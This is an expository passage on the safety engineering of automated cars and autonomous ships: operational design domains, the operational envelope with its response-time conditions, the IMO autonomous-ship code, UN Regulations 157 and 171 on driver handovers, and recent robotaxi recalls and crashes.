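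Companies can widen the domain in stages as evidence comes in. Waymo opened in San Antonio in February with a service area of 60 square miles, and launched in Denver in September while it was still testing its cars in snow. But early stages provide little evidence about later ones, since miles driven on dry roads, however many, don't show whether the system can drive in snow. The domain can also shrink. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and the company then stopped driving on freeways in every state.

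### Rain that begins during the journey

Shakeri's formula determines whether the car is within its domain at a single moment. If rain hovers around 5 mm an hour, the car in the sample would leave and re-enter its domain every few seconds. Shakeri leaves duration to later work. Engineers could average the rainfall over a period such as a minute, and set a lower rainfall limit for starting a trip than for continuing one.

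The fallback is harder to keep within the domain's rain limit, because a car that needs two minutes to reach a safe stopping place may face 8 mm of rain an hour by the time it gets there. Its engineers therefore have to design and test the fallback for heavier rain than the domain permits. A narrow domain reduces how much the car must be able to do in bad weather, but the car must still be able to reach safety in it.

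Forecasts help operators prepare for a storm, but they don't always keep cars off flooded streets. On November 18, 2026, San Francisco's centre received 58.7 millimetres of rain, almost the average for all of November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). It suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m., but by the mayor's count at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before remote staff moved her car into the right-hand lane.

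### A flooded road inside the approved area

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially untraversable water and "proceeded at reduced speed". Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. No one was hurt.

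A map of approved streets would not have helped, because the street was approved and only the water made it dangerous. The car detected the water but had no effective rule connecting that observation with a decision to stop. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow without stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. Because the defect involved two attributes, flooding and higher road speed, tests of pairs of attributes could in principle have exposed it, if the list had included flooded lanes and the testers had required the car to stop.

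On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads from what it calls the "approved scope of operation". These conditions had presumably been within the scope until then. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after the update set the new boundary. A weather restriction covers whole areas and hours, but water collects in particular dips in the road, so a restriction broad enough to cover every dip would also prevent many trips on dry streets.

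Stopping for all water also causes problems, as when the cars in San Francisco blocked junctions and other drivers had to go around them. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that slowing without stopping was an over-correction, because earlier versions had halted in traffic for small puddles. This explanation is the outlet's guess, but the trade-off between blocking traffic and driving into floodwater is real. A depth limit would settle what the car should do, but engineers would still have to find a way to measure the depth of murky water as the car approaches it.

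### A condition the sensors cannot detect

The car checks whether it is within its domain using only the conditions it measures. If it cannot detect smoke, the check passes with or without smoke. Shakeri mentions cars that lack smoke detectors, and also cars whose sensors work well enough in smoke that their designers can ignore it. The specifications for both could look identical, but leaving out smoke is a gap for the first kind and a sound decision backed by evidence for the second.

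A system with the right sensors may still fail to recognise what they record. In July 2026 Waymo recalled its system because cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the zone. Excluding roadworks from the system's domain, as in the sample table, would have no effect in the second case, because the software would still classify the car as inside the domain.

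Manufacturers can work around such a gap with information from other sources. A road authority can report its construction sites, and air temperature can stand in for ice that a camera doesn't detect. But a temperature limit also excludes many cold, dry mornings when the car would have driven safely, and outside reports can be out of date or corrupted, two problems on Koopman and Fratrik's list. If neither a sensor nor a substitute is good enough, the manufacturer can either show that the car is safe in the condition anyway or keep it away from places where the condition could occur.

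### Drawing the boundary narrowly

A manufacturer that excludes snow from its system's operating conditions has no duty to make the car drive itself in snow. Excluding snow may well be the responsible choice, but the manufacturer then has a duty to keep the car from driving itself in snow. In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat does part of this work, while in a driverless taxi the company does all of it.

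Narrowing the domain far enough would make the manufacturer's promise worthless. Suppose the sample domain excludes every moment at which a pedestrian is on the motorway. Any collision with a pedestrian would then happen outside the domain. The exclusion is objective, so it meets ISO's requirement for objective boundaries. But the user may learn she has left the domain only when someone steps out from behind a broken-down van, too late for her to act. Under the HAVEit researchers' ordering, she can't be responsible for what she is unable to do.

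A fairer test of a boundary is whether the car, or the person who must act, can recognise it early enough. Heavy rain usually meets this test, but the pedestrian behind the van doesn't. The system must therefore be able to respond to him inside its domain, even if people rarely walk on motorways.

The San Antonio recall suggests that restricting the conditions in which a system operates isn't enough to satisfy a regulator. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall but listed the restriction as an interim remedy and asked Waymo to describe the actual remedy in an amended report. This evidence is modest, because the recall was voluntary and Waymo itself had called the restriction interim. The recall does show that Waymo treated its car's behaviour in a flood as a defect even after excluding the conditions that led to it.

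Parties other than the manufacturer can also partly decide where the boundary lies. Mut and colleagues assume that the developer determines what the system can do safely, while a third party controls the domain in which it may do it. The California freeway order had that effect. Buyers have some power as well. ISO notes that a city council can write a domain into its requirements when it procures an automated service, so a manufacturer whose domain excludes rain will have trouble selling to a rainy city such as Bergen.

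## Sharing functions between people and automation by response time

An operational design domain describes the conditions in which the automation can work, such as wave heights and traffic densities. A company that wants no human operator can base much of its specification on this description. Most designers of autonomous ships, however, expect people to keep part of the job. One person may be watching from a control room on shore while another sleeps in a cabin below the bridge, and the operational design domain doesn't specify what either of them should do, or how soon.

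### Why ships need more than a domain

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, argue that the operational design domain is inadequate for ships because it leaves out the human's responsibilities. A large ship costs much more than a car and can do much more damage, so it is worth paying someone on shore to supervise it. Most merchant ships are also slow and have room to manoeuvre, which gives the supervisor time to understand the situation before acting.

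Other ships also matter because most have people at the helm. Engineers can model wind, visibility and the shape of a coast, but they can't know what those people will do in a complicated crossing, and acting on the software's best guess may be too risky. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), add that once a control room exists, it is usually cheaper to leave the hardest situations to its staff than to automate them.

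The 2021 proposal also had a commercial motive. Norway's maritime authority and the classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and check them, wanted a description of a ship's actual operations before approving it. Of the six sets of guidelines that Rødseth and colleagues compared, five required a description of the specific area where the ship would sail. An owner who moved the ship to another fjord, or sold it, might have to pay for much of the approval again.

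### The operational envelope

The operational envelope has two parts. The first is a state space, O, which contains every combination of conditions in which the ship and its supporting systems should work. These conditions can be external, such as wind and traffic, or internal, such as which sensors are working and how stable the ship is. A failed radar therefore puts the ship in a different state, whereas insects on a car's sensor leave its written domain unchanged. The space also includes fixed constraints, such as sailing only in daylight.

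The second part is the function mapping, which specifies who does what in each state. For each function j, the designer divides O into pieces Mⱼ₁, Mⱼ₂ and so on, and assigns the work within each piece to people, automation or both. For example, the work of navigating in sheltered water consists of keeping to a track and speed, detecting objects, and avoiding obstacles. A function may be inactive in some pieces, as cargo handling is at sea.

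The mapping must satisfy two rules for every function j:

Mⱼ₁ ∪ Mⱼ₂ ∪ … = O, so every state has an assignment;

Mⱼₖ ∩ Mⱼₗ = ∅ whenever k ≠ l, so no state has two.

(The formula in the paper asks only that no state belong to all of a function's pieces at once, but the text makes clear that the pieces must not overlap.)

Suppose a designer gives navigation to the automation when fewer than five ships are nearby and to the operator when more than five are. With exactly five ships nearby, neither is responsible for navigation, which violates the first rule. If she changes the limits to "five or fewer" and "five or more", both are responsible at exactly five, and each may leave it to the other. Both mistakes are easy to make in a long document, and a computer can find them if the designer has written the limits as numbers.

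States outside the envelope O belong to the fallback space. In one of these states, a ship might stop and hold its position until an operator takes control. Rødseth and colleagues call this a minimum risk condition because a fully safe condition may be impossible to define. For example, a ship with a stopped engine can still drift. A planned handover to a person happens inside the envelope as part of normal operation, so it is not a fallback. In a Level 3 car, however, the person who takes over is performing the fallback.

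### The response-time condition

The mapping can assign a function to the automation while the operator is away only if she can return in time. To check this, Rødseth and colleagues compare her maximum response time, T_MR, with the automation's response deadline, T_DL, in the same situation.

Suppose the automation alerts her at time zero. It can keep the ship safe until T_DL at the earliest, and she is ready by T_MR at the latest. The handover works even in the worst case if

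T_DL > T_MR.

Average response times would not be enough, because an operator who usually responds in a minute but occasionally takes fifteen will still miss some twelve-minute deadlines.

The operator's response time ends when she is ready to act, but a large ship may then need minutes to turn. Her deadline must therefore be the last moment when a manoeuvre could still prevent a collision. Rødseth and Wennersberg also make the deadline depend on how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it won't need her. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close at 30 knots, so if the radar detects the other ship 12 nautical miles away, they would meet in 24 minutes. If turning clear takes 5 minutes, the deadline is 19 minutes after detection, however well the software steers.

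Combining the two times gives four modes of operation:

| Mode | Operator | Response deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | Must stay at the controls | Zero |
| Operator assisted | Stays nearby and judges for herself how long she can leave | Above zero, but the automation can't calculate it |
| Autonomous control | Away, with a known maximum response time | Calculated by the automation, and longer than her response time |
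| Full autonomy | Not at the controls | Unlimited |

In the operator-assisted mode, the ship might be safe alone for half an hour, but nobody can rely on that because the automation can't predict when that period will end. Fjørtoft and Rødseth described an earlier version of the scheme in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*. They expected artificial intelligence to create many such cases, because its designers may not know whether it will always find a safe solution.

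The condition also shrinks the area in which a ship can operate unattended. If the automation alerts the operator only at the edge of its domain, she has to be ready at once. It must therefore alert her earlier, and it can work alone only where she would still have time to take over before the ship reaches that edge. Rødseth and Wennersberg call this constrained autonomy.

A ship has many functions, and each has its own deadline in a given state. The ship's deadline is the shortest of them:

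T_DL = min(T_DL,₁, T_DL,₂, …).

### A ship with two deadlines

On a hypothetical cargo ship crossing a bay at night, the navigation system can run unaided for 12 minutes after an alert and the power system for 60, so a person must respond within 12 minutes. A remote operator who needs 1 minute would respond in time, but a sleeping crew who need 20 would be 8 minutes late. Extending the power system's limit to two hours would not help, because the navigation system sets the deadline. The owner could instead fit a better radar, keep an officer awake, or employ the remote operator.

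The figures of 1 and 20 minutes are rough indications from Rødseth and colleagues. Rødseth and Wennersberg think a remote operator would very likely need less than a minute. They rely partly on an experiment in which car drivers needed about seven seconds, but note that people build up an understanding of a ship differently. Fjørtoft and Rødseth allowed up to two minutes for remote operators and ten for operators who might be asleep. With ten minutes instead of 20, the sleeping crew in the example would pass the test. The result for the same ship therefore depends on which estimate the assessor uses, and an owner who wants to let the crew sleep would need to time their responses on several nights.

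The German project B ZERO, which aims to leave the bridge unwatched for eight hours while the crew stays on board, had to choose such thresholds for a real ship. In *Learning to Swim*, Ugé and Hochgeschurz list 15 factors that can end autonomous operation. If the ship must give way to another and will pass within 1.5 nautical miles of it in 12 minutes or less, the system calls an officer to assess the situation. She can choose one of the manoeuvres it suggests or take over. In winds of force 8 or more, she must take over immediately.

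An officer who needed 20 minutes would reach the bridge 8 minutes after the ships had passed or collided. The system should normally prevent such a close approach, so the call is a backup, but it is useful only if the officer is awake and nearby. The thresholds are also preliminary, based on two workshops and a questionnaire answered by six project partners, four of whom had nautical experience. The project intends to let the ship's master adjust many of the limits, because a roll that is dangerous for one ship may be harmless for another. That seems sensible, but it also lets the master change the conditions under which she is responsible for taking over.

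A single response time for the whole ship can be misleading. Suppose the remote operator can take over navigation in 1 minute, but restoring power requires an engineer who needs 90 minutes to reach the ship by boat. The operator's response time is well within the ship's 12-minute deadline, but the power would run out half an hour before the engineer arrived. It is safer to compare the deadline and response time for each function separately, using the response time of the person who would do the work.

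Remote operators may also be responsible for several ships. Rødseth and Wennersberg assume that one operator handles up to six, while colleagues in a back office take on the harder incidents. If those colleagues are busy and one ship occupies the operator for 15 minutes, a second ship that calls just after the first will wait about 16 minutes, though it may need a response within 12. The operator's maximum response time therefore depends on how often ships call for help at the same time, which is more likely in storms and busy straits.

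### From Orkanger to Trondheim

Rødseth and colleagues tried their method on a short voyage in Norway, from Orkanger to Trondheim. They divided the trip into ten sailing legs and port operations, and the return trip added another ten. Many of the 20 operations were alike, so the researchers grouped these into six general "use cases", each covering a range of conditions. One use case was transit through sheltered water.

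Three functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation) needed only eight mappings. One mapping covers energy production throughout the voyage. Navigation uses the same mapping in port and in dense traffic because the operator is in control in both. Berthing and leaving the berth share another, in which the operator also has to control the mooring and charging systems.

The grouping leaves fewer descriptions for someone to write and an authority to approve. It reduces testing much less, because each use case still contains many combinations of wind, traffic and faults.

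The larger saving comes when the ship moves. Let U₁₁, U₁₂ and so on be the approved use cases, which together make up the envelope O₁, and let U₂₁, U₂₂ and so on be the ones needed in the new area, which make up O₂. If every new use case fits inside an approved one, the new envelope fits inside the old:

if for every j there is an i such that U₂ⱼ ⊆ U₁ᵢ, then O₂ ⊆ O₁.

The approved mappings then cover every state the ship should meet in the new area. In practice, the owner would compare ranges. If the authority has approved sheltered transit in waves of up to 2 metres with at least 5 metres of water under the keel, a route with 1.5-metre waves and 8 metres of water passes. A route with 2.5-metre waves fails, even if it has no traffic. The test is slightly too strict, because a new use case that spans two approved ones fails even when the authority has approved every state in it. Splitting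 that use case in two solves the problem.

A more serious weakness is that the test compares only the listed variables. If nobody listed tidal currents because the original fjord had weak ones, a route through a strait with strong currents could still pass the test. Shakeri's cars without smoke detectors had the same problem.

The list of functions can also have gaps. The rule that every state must have an assignment applies only to listed functions. It would not have revealed that Cruise had apparently given nobody the job of calling an ambulance, because an unlisted function has no mapping to check.

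Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that approval depends on a complete set of use cases and functions, and that researchers are still working on how to ensure the set is complete. They recommend templates for the phases of a voyage and the processes on board, together with standard software-design diagrams. A template would help a designer who forgot a function such as anchoring only if the template included that function.

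Like Shakeri's formula, their two rules apply to one state at a time, so control could pass back and forth every few minutes while the number of nearby ships fluctuates around five. Rødseth and colleagues describe handovers in a separate diagram, in which the automation alerts the operator to intervene, keeps control until she does, and activates the fallback if she has not intervened by the deadline. The classification society Lloyd's Register, in later research with the University of Warwick, includes such transitions in the envelope, along with the configuration of the ship's systems and the allocation of tasks between people and automation. According to Rødseth and colleagues, its 2017 code for unmanned vessels did not discuss that allocation.

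### What the international code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has since built the envelope into its code for autonomous ships. The code, which is voluntary and applies to cargo ships, took effect on July 1, 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 1, 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026).

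The code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) requires a clearly defined envelope for the ship as a whole and an operational design domain for each automated or remotely operated system. If fog takes a camera outside its domain, the ship is in a "degraded state", but it can continue as long as its other systems keep it within its envelope. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state its designers defined beforehand.

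The envelope has to include the division of functions and tasks between people and systems. For each mode of operation, the owner should also state:

- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
- which "agent", human or software, performs each function;
- who or what supervises it;
- whether each agent is on board or elsewhere;
- which other systems and staff take part.

A summary of the allocation accompanies the ship's safety certificate, so an inspector can read it.

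The code defines an agent as a person or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", so software can have role responsibility for steering. But a human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode and should have the means to intervene. By the HAVEit researchers' ordering, holding the master responsible is fair only if the master is also able to intervene, which depends largely on time. The code's section on human oversight calls for "ample time" to understand the situation and take over, but gives no number of minutes or formula.

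The same section says that the responsible crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Taken literally, this would rule out a sleeping crew with nobody on shore. But combined with the response-time condition, it might allow the crew to sleep whenever the deadline is longer than the time they need to wake up and take control. Flag states, which approve the ships, could reasonably disagree about this until the rules become more specific. Cyprus Mail reports that IMO planned to gather experience with the voluntary code before resuming work on the mandatory one in 2028.

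IMO also puts the geographic area back into the envelope, which Rødseth and colleagues had wanted to limit to general conditions. When a change of operation alters the assumptions behind an approval, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the flag state may decide how much work that involves. The subset test could help justify a short reassessment, but the code does not make approval in a new area automatic. The code's example of a change that may need review is a control centre approved for one ship taking on a second.

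### When the work doesn't divide cleanly

To use the envelope, designers must be able to divide the work into functions and decide who performs each one. Some work is hard to divide because what one party does affects what the other should do next. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested what happens when designers make a software partner more autonomous without helping it coordinate with its human teammate.

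The study used a simple computer game in which a person and a software agent each moved a figure through nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to deliver in a set order. They couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in its current room. The agent carried out its tasks without mistakes, so any problems would come from the teamwork. The only information it shared was when it had finished a task.

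The 24 participants, all students at Delft University of Technology, played with four versions of the agent. The first needed an order for every small step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second combined some of these steps. The third could find or deliver a block of a given colour by itself, and the fourth needed only one order to pursue the whole goal.

As the agent became more autonomous, participants found it less demanding to manage but harder to tell what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were statistically significant. With the fourth version, the two players wasted time holding blocks of the same colour, which hardly ever happened with the other versions, and the agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often. Fifteen participants thought their team had done best with the third version, and four chose the fourth.

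The effect on speed is much less certain. Participants took longer on average with the fourth version than with the third, but the differences among the versions were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83 percent of participants were not fastest with the most autonomous agent, but we would expect about 75 percent if the version made no difference. In a group of 24, that gap amounts to two people. Participants also lost ten blocks in total, five of them with the fourth version, which is too few to establish much.

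The experiment is therefore good evidence that greater autonomy can make a partner harder to follow and cause more clashes, but only weak evidence that it slows the team down. No version had a highly autonomous agent that shared its plans, so the experiment can't show how many of these problems better communication would have prevented. A clear division of labour might also have helped. If the agent had handled the red blocks and the person the blue ones, they would not have picked up the same colour, though they could still have met in a doorway.

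Functions on a ship can affect one another. For example, loading cargo changes a ship's stability, and therefore how sharply it can safely turn. In the Orkanger example, the designers dealt with one such link by giving the operator the mooring and charging systems along with navigation while the ship berths. The two rules would not have required this, because they apply to each function separately.

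The students' difficulty in following the agent also matters for the response-time condition, because an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing will probably need longer to understand the situation when it calls her. Johnson and colleagues measured awareness rather than takeover times, so the size of this effect on a ship is unknown. But if new software extends the navigation deadline from 12 minutes to 15, and the operator now spends the night on other work, her old response time of 1 minute may no longer be correct.

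## Returning control to a driver or a remote operator

The driver of a Level 3 car is already in her seat but may have only about ten seconds to take over, while a ship's officer asleep below the bridge may have 12 minutes. Regulators have therefore specified the car's handover in much finer detail. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to cars that keep their lane and control their speed without input from the driver, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Its original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 only if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

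### From the first warning to the stop

The car must check that the driver is ready to take over before a handover is needed. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unfastens her belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has detected fewer, it warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues the request. A Level 3 user who falls asleep could therefore be asleep for about 45 seconds before the car issues the request.

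The car must also recognise every situation in which it has to hand over, and the manufacturer has to declare the types of situation in advance. For an event that the car knows about beforehand, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. The car has to give her at least ten seconds, and it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² after that. If it holds its speed v until it brakes, the request must come at least

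distance = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

before the exit. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, this is 361 + 163 = 524 metres. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

If the car has no advance information about an event, it must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a fallen load 200 metres ahead would reach it in about five and a half seconds, so the driver can't have the full ten seconds to take over. The car itself therefore has to brake for the load, and the regulation allows it to stop during the request if something blocks its path.

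At 130 km/h with an unresponsive driver, the sequence looks like this:

| Time after the request begins | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, suspends films and other activities on its built-in screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and starts the manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition |
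| About 19 seconds | Comes to a stop, if it starts braking at 10 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² |

If the driver responds, the car must confirm that she means to take over. She can switch the system off with a deliberate action, such as a double press of a button, while the car confirms that she has control of the steering. She can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the car confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking mainly at the road ahead. Braking without holding the wheel slows the car and triggers a takeover request, but does not transfer the driving to her.

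After the car returns control to the driver, it must not switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling its speed. This rule guards against confusion over who is steering, which worried the HAVEit engineers. Emergency braking stays available, and the car may gradually reduce its steering assistance while the driver gets used to driving again.

If nobody takes over, the car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be on the hard shoulder or in its own lane. Once it has stopped, it may not move off without manual input, and the system stays unavailable until someone restarts the engine. The Cruise car in San Francisco had no effective rule of this kind.

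Under these rules, a slow response usually leads to a stop. The slow user in the earlier example would not become responsible for driving before she was able to take over. As an exception, the car may start the stopping manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The regulation allows for the possibility that the car can then no longer meet the other requirements.

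The regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds before the stopping manoeuvre begins, but it sets no maximum in seconds for when the manoeuvre must begin. The newer UN Regulation 185, adopted in June 2026, may leave more of the timing to manufacturers. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, it covers Level 3 systems and their transitions to manual driving, and generally requires manufacturers to demonstrate safety in a safety case instead of meeting fixed performance figures.

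### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A driver can grip the wheel long before she understands what is happening around her. Becker and colleagues cited figures of under a second to start steering and about ten seconds to refocus. These figures come from different studies, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of how long regaining understanding takes. But they suggest that counting only the time to touch the controls would make a handover look much safer than it is.

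The ten-second rule protects a slow driver, but it does less for one who responds too fast. She could look up, take the wheel after two seconds and pass the car's attention check. If she needs ten seconds to refocus, she would then drive for eight seconds without fully understanding the traffic. Having looked only at the road ahead, she might not know that a motorcycle has been behind her left shoulder for the past minute.

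In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks include watching for rare faults, which people do badly when little happens for long periods, and taking over in unusual conditions, which takes more skill than the routine work. Operators get less practice at that skill because the machine now does most of the routine work. They also no longer know the state of the plant from controlling it, so they have to work it out after the alarm sounds. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most investment in operator training.

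Regulation 157 fits her description closely. Its examples of unplanned events that require a handover are roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. Drivers who let the car drive on every clear day will get much of their motorway practice in these conditions, with a few seconds' notice.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't show how much skill motorists lose. A commuter still drives to and from the motorway, whereas an operator at a highly automated plant may go months without controlling anything by hand. The commuter is also less essential than the plant operator because the car can stop by itself. Practice handovers in good weather would help somewhat, but a driver who expects a drill will probably respond faster than one who is watching a film.

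### Keeping the driver responsible at Level 2

A driver who supervises a Level 2 car can't count on a takeover request. The car may alert her if it detects that she has looked away or that it has reached a limit. But if it fails to detect an obstacle, she has to recognize the need to take over, understand the situation and act without a prompt. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the new rules for automated driving don't cover assisted systems, so they don't change this.

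*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist the driver but never replace her, so she remains responsible even when the system starts a manoeuvre itself. The regulation acknowledges that such manoeuvres may not always comply with every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. Safety analysts similarly counted on the driver when they rated malfunctions.

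Keeping a person responsible also affects how precisely regulators specify the machine. Regulation 171 uses three grades of wording:

- "shall", for requirements that the system must always meet;
- "shall aim to", where circumstances may prevent it from succeeding;
- "shall be designed to", where an examiner can judge the design more easily than the performance.

The softer wording, that a system "aims to" do something, is easier to justify when a driver is present, because the driver is supposed to act if the system fails to do it.

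The car has to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, her eyes are on the road, or both. If she ignores its warnings, the car must stop. The regulation recognises that drivers come to trust a better system more and supervise it less. It also states that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but currently can't directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, describes amendments that a UN working party endorsed in January 2026. They would let a car overtake or make other manoeuvres without asking the driver to confirm them. The driver could take her hands off the wheel on motorways, but would have to keep them on it on other roads, including city streets. The car would check that she was looking ahead.

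ETSC objects that people are bad at supervising machines for long periods, and that a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else. The driver would remain fully responsible legally while having less and less to do. ETSC also complains that the European Union has no central agency monitoring crashes involving these systems, so problems could go unnoticed.

Part of this objection is hard to dispute, because Regulation 171 already states that drivers become less watchful and that monitoring can't directly assess their thoughts. It is still uncertain whether better eye tracking and warnings would prevent more crashes than hands-free driving would cause. ETSC refers to extensive research on inattention, but its statement doesn't estimate how the two compare.

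Norway's delegate welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assisted systems too close to automated ones, according to the meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The working party nevertheless sent the draft forward for a vote in June. The suppliers' association CLEPA, which helped develop the original regulation, had earlier welcomed it and stressed that the driver stayed fully responsible for monitoring. This describes the driver's duty accurately but doesn't answer ETSC's doubt about whether she can perform it.

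A further proposal would extend hands-off driving beyond motorways. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises an April draft that would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) gives the definition of these roads proposed in May: at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the directions, and no junctions, railway crossings or pedestrian crossings at road level. These limits exclude many hazards, but a car could still encounter a broken-down lorry.

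### The Changan crash in Jiangxi

A lorry broke down in the left lane while overtaking on an expressway in Ruijin, in China's Jiangxi Province, at about 3:41 a.m. on October 2, 2025. Its driver tried to restart it, called his fleet operator and put four cones behind it. According to the official investigation described in Global Times' *Fatal expressway crash involving assisted-driving system sparks debate over driver responsibility*, a Changan Qiyuan A07 joined the expressway at 3:54, and its driver switched on the assistance system at 3:59:34. The car hit the lorry less than a minute later, killing all three people in the car.

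Data in Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026) show that in the last seconds before the crash, the driver had both hands off the wheel from 4:00:00 to 4:00:13 and pressed neither pedal from 4:00:09 to 4:00:14. The road was unlit, and neither the driver nor the system braked effectively, according to Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Fatal Highway Crash* (2026).

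A handover under Regulation 157 begins when the car detects that it needs one. The Changan apparently never recognised the lorry as a reason to brake, and it would have needed the same recognition to ask the driver to take over because of the lorry. The driver was the only safeguard left, and he had taken his hands off the wheel 26 seconds after switching the system on. That was too soon for long-term boredom to explain, although he may have learned to trust the system on earlier trips.

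Changan stated that the system was designed for expressways and other roads in good condition, and might fail to detect obstacles in low light. If so, it was poorly suited to an unlit road at four in the morning, but the car let the driver switch it on. A Level 3 system approved under Regulation 157 may activate only if environmental conditions allow it to operate. At Level 2, Changan could rely on the driver to apply a limit he may not have known about.

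The investigators found both drivers directly responsible, the car's driver for being distracted and the lorry's driver for operating a vehicle that did not meet technical standards, failing to set up warnings properly and not reporting the breakdown promptly. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* omits the lorry driver's responsibility and presents the crash mainly as a case of over-reliance on assisted driving. That account is too simple, because a lorry standing in an unlit fast lane would have endangered any driver. The investigators did not publish an estimate of whether an attentive driver could have stopped in time, so their published findings can't establish how much difference the car driver's attention would have made.

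*Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that involved Ford's partial automation. In both, the records show no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact. The investigators identified limitations in driver monitoring but also drunk driving, so the crashes do not isolate the effect of the automation.

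China's new standard for Level 2 systems, which takes effect in January, requires monitoring inside the cabin and a steering wheel that detects human skin. According to City News Service, some drivers had hung weights on the wheel to imitate the pull of a hand. The new wheel would have detected at once that the Changan driver had let go, but he had only about 14 seconds left. A warning would have had to come early in that period and get him to pay attention as well as put his hands back on the wheel.

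Stopping the car when the driver doesn't respond creates its own hazard. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that on February 1, a driver on another Jiangxi expressway took both hands off the wheel of a borrowed car while trying out its assistance system. The car detected this, slowed down and stopped, and a lorry hit it from behind. No one was hurt, and the police held the driver fully responsible. The report doesn't state where the car stopped or what warnings it gave. Still, a car that stops in a traffic lane is in much the same position as the broken-down lorry that the Changan hit.

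### Driving from a distance and giving advice

In a driverless taxi, no one in the vehicle can take over, so the company may ask a person elsewhere to help. SAE International distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a person performs some or all of the driving in real time, for example with a steering wheel and pedals in an office. In remote assistance, the automated driving system keeps driving, and a person gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage.

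Suppose a driverless taxi stops behind a van. A remote driver would steer around it and watch for oncoming traffic herself. A remote assistant might confirm that the van is parked and mark a path around it, but the car would still decide when the gap was large enough and brake if a cyclist appeared. The assistant can be responsible for judging correctly whether the van is parked, but not for braking for the cyclist if the company has given her no way to brake.

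Delay makes remote driving harder, because video takes time to reach the operator and her commands take time to reach the car. If the two delays total a quarter of a second, the car travels an extra 3.5 metres at 50 km/h, or 5.6 metres at 80 km/h, beyond the distance it covers while she reacts. A longer or less predictable delay may leave her unable to avoid a pedestrian whom a driver in the car could have avoided, so the company has to lower the speed or have the car avoid collisions itself.

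A remote assistant can tolerate a longer delay if the car can wait safely for her answer, but the Cruise car moved off before its remote staff had connected. An assistant can be responsible for approving a movement only if the car stays still until her approval arrives.

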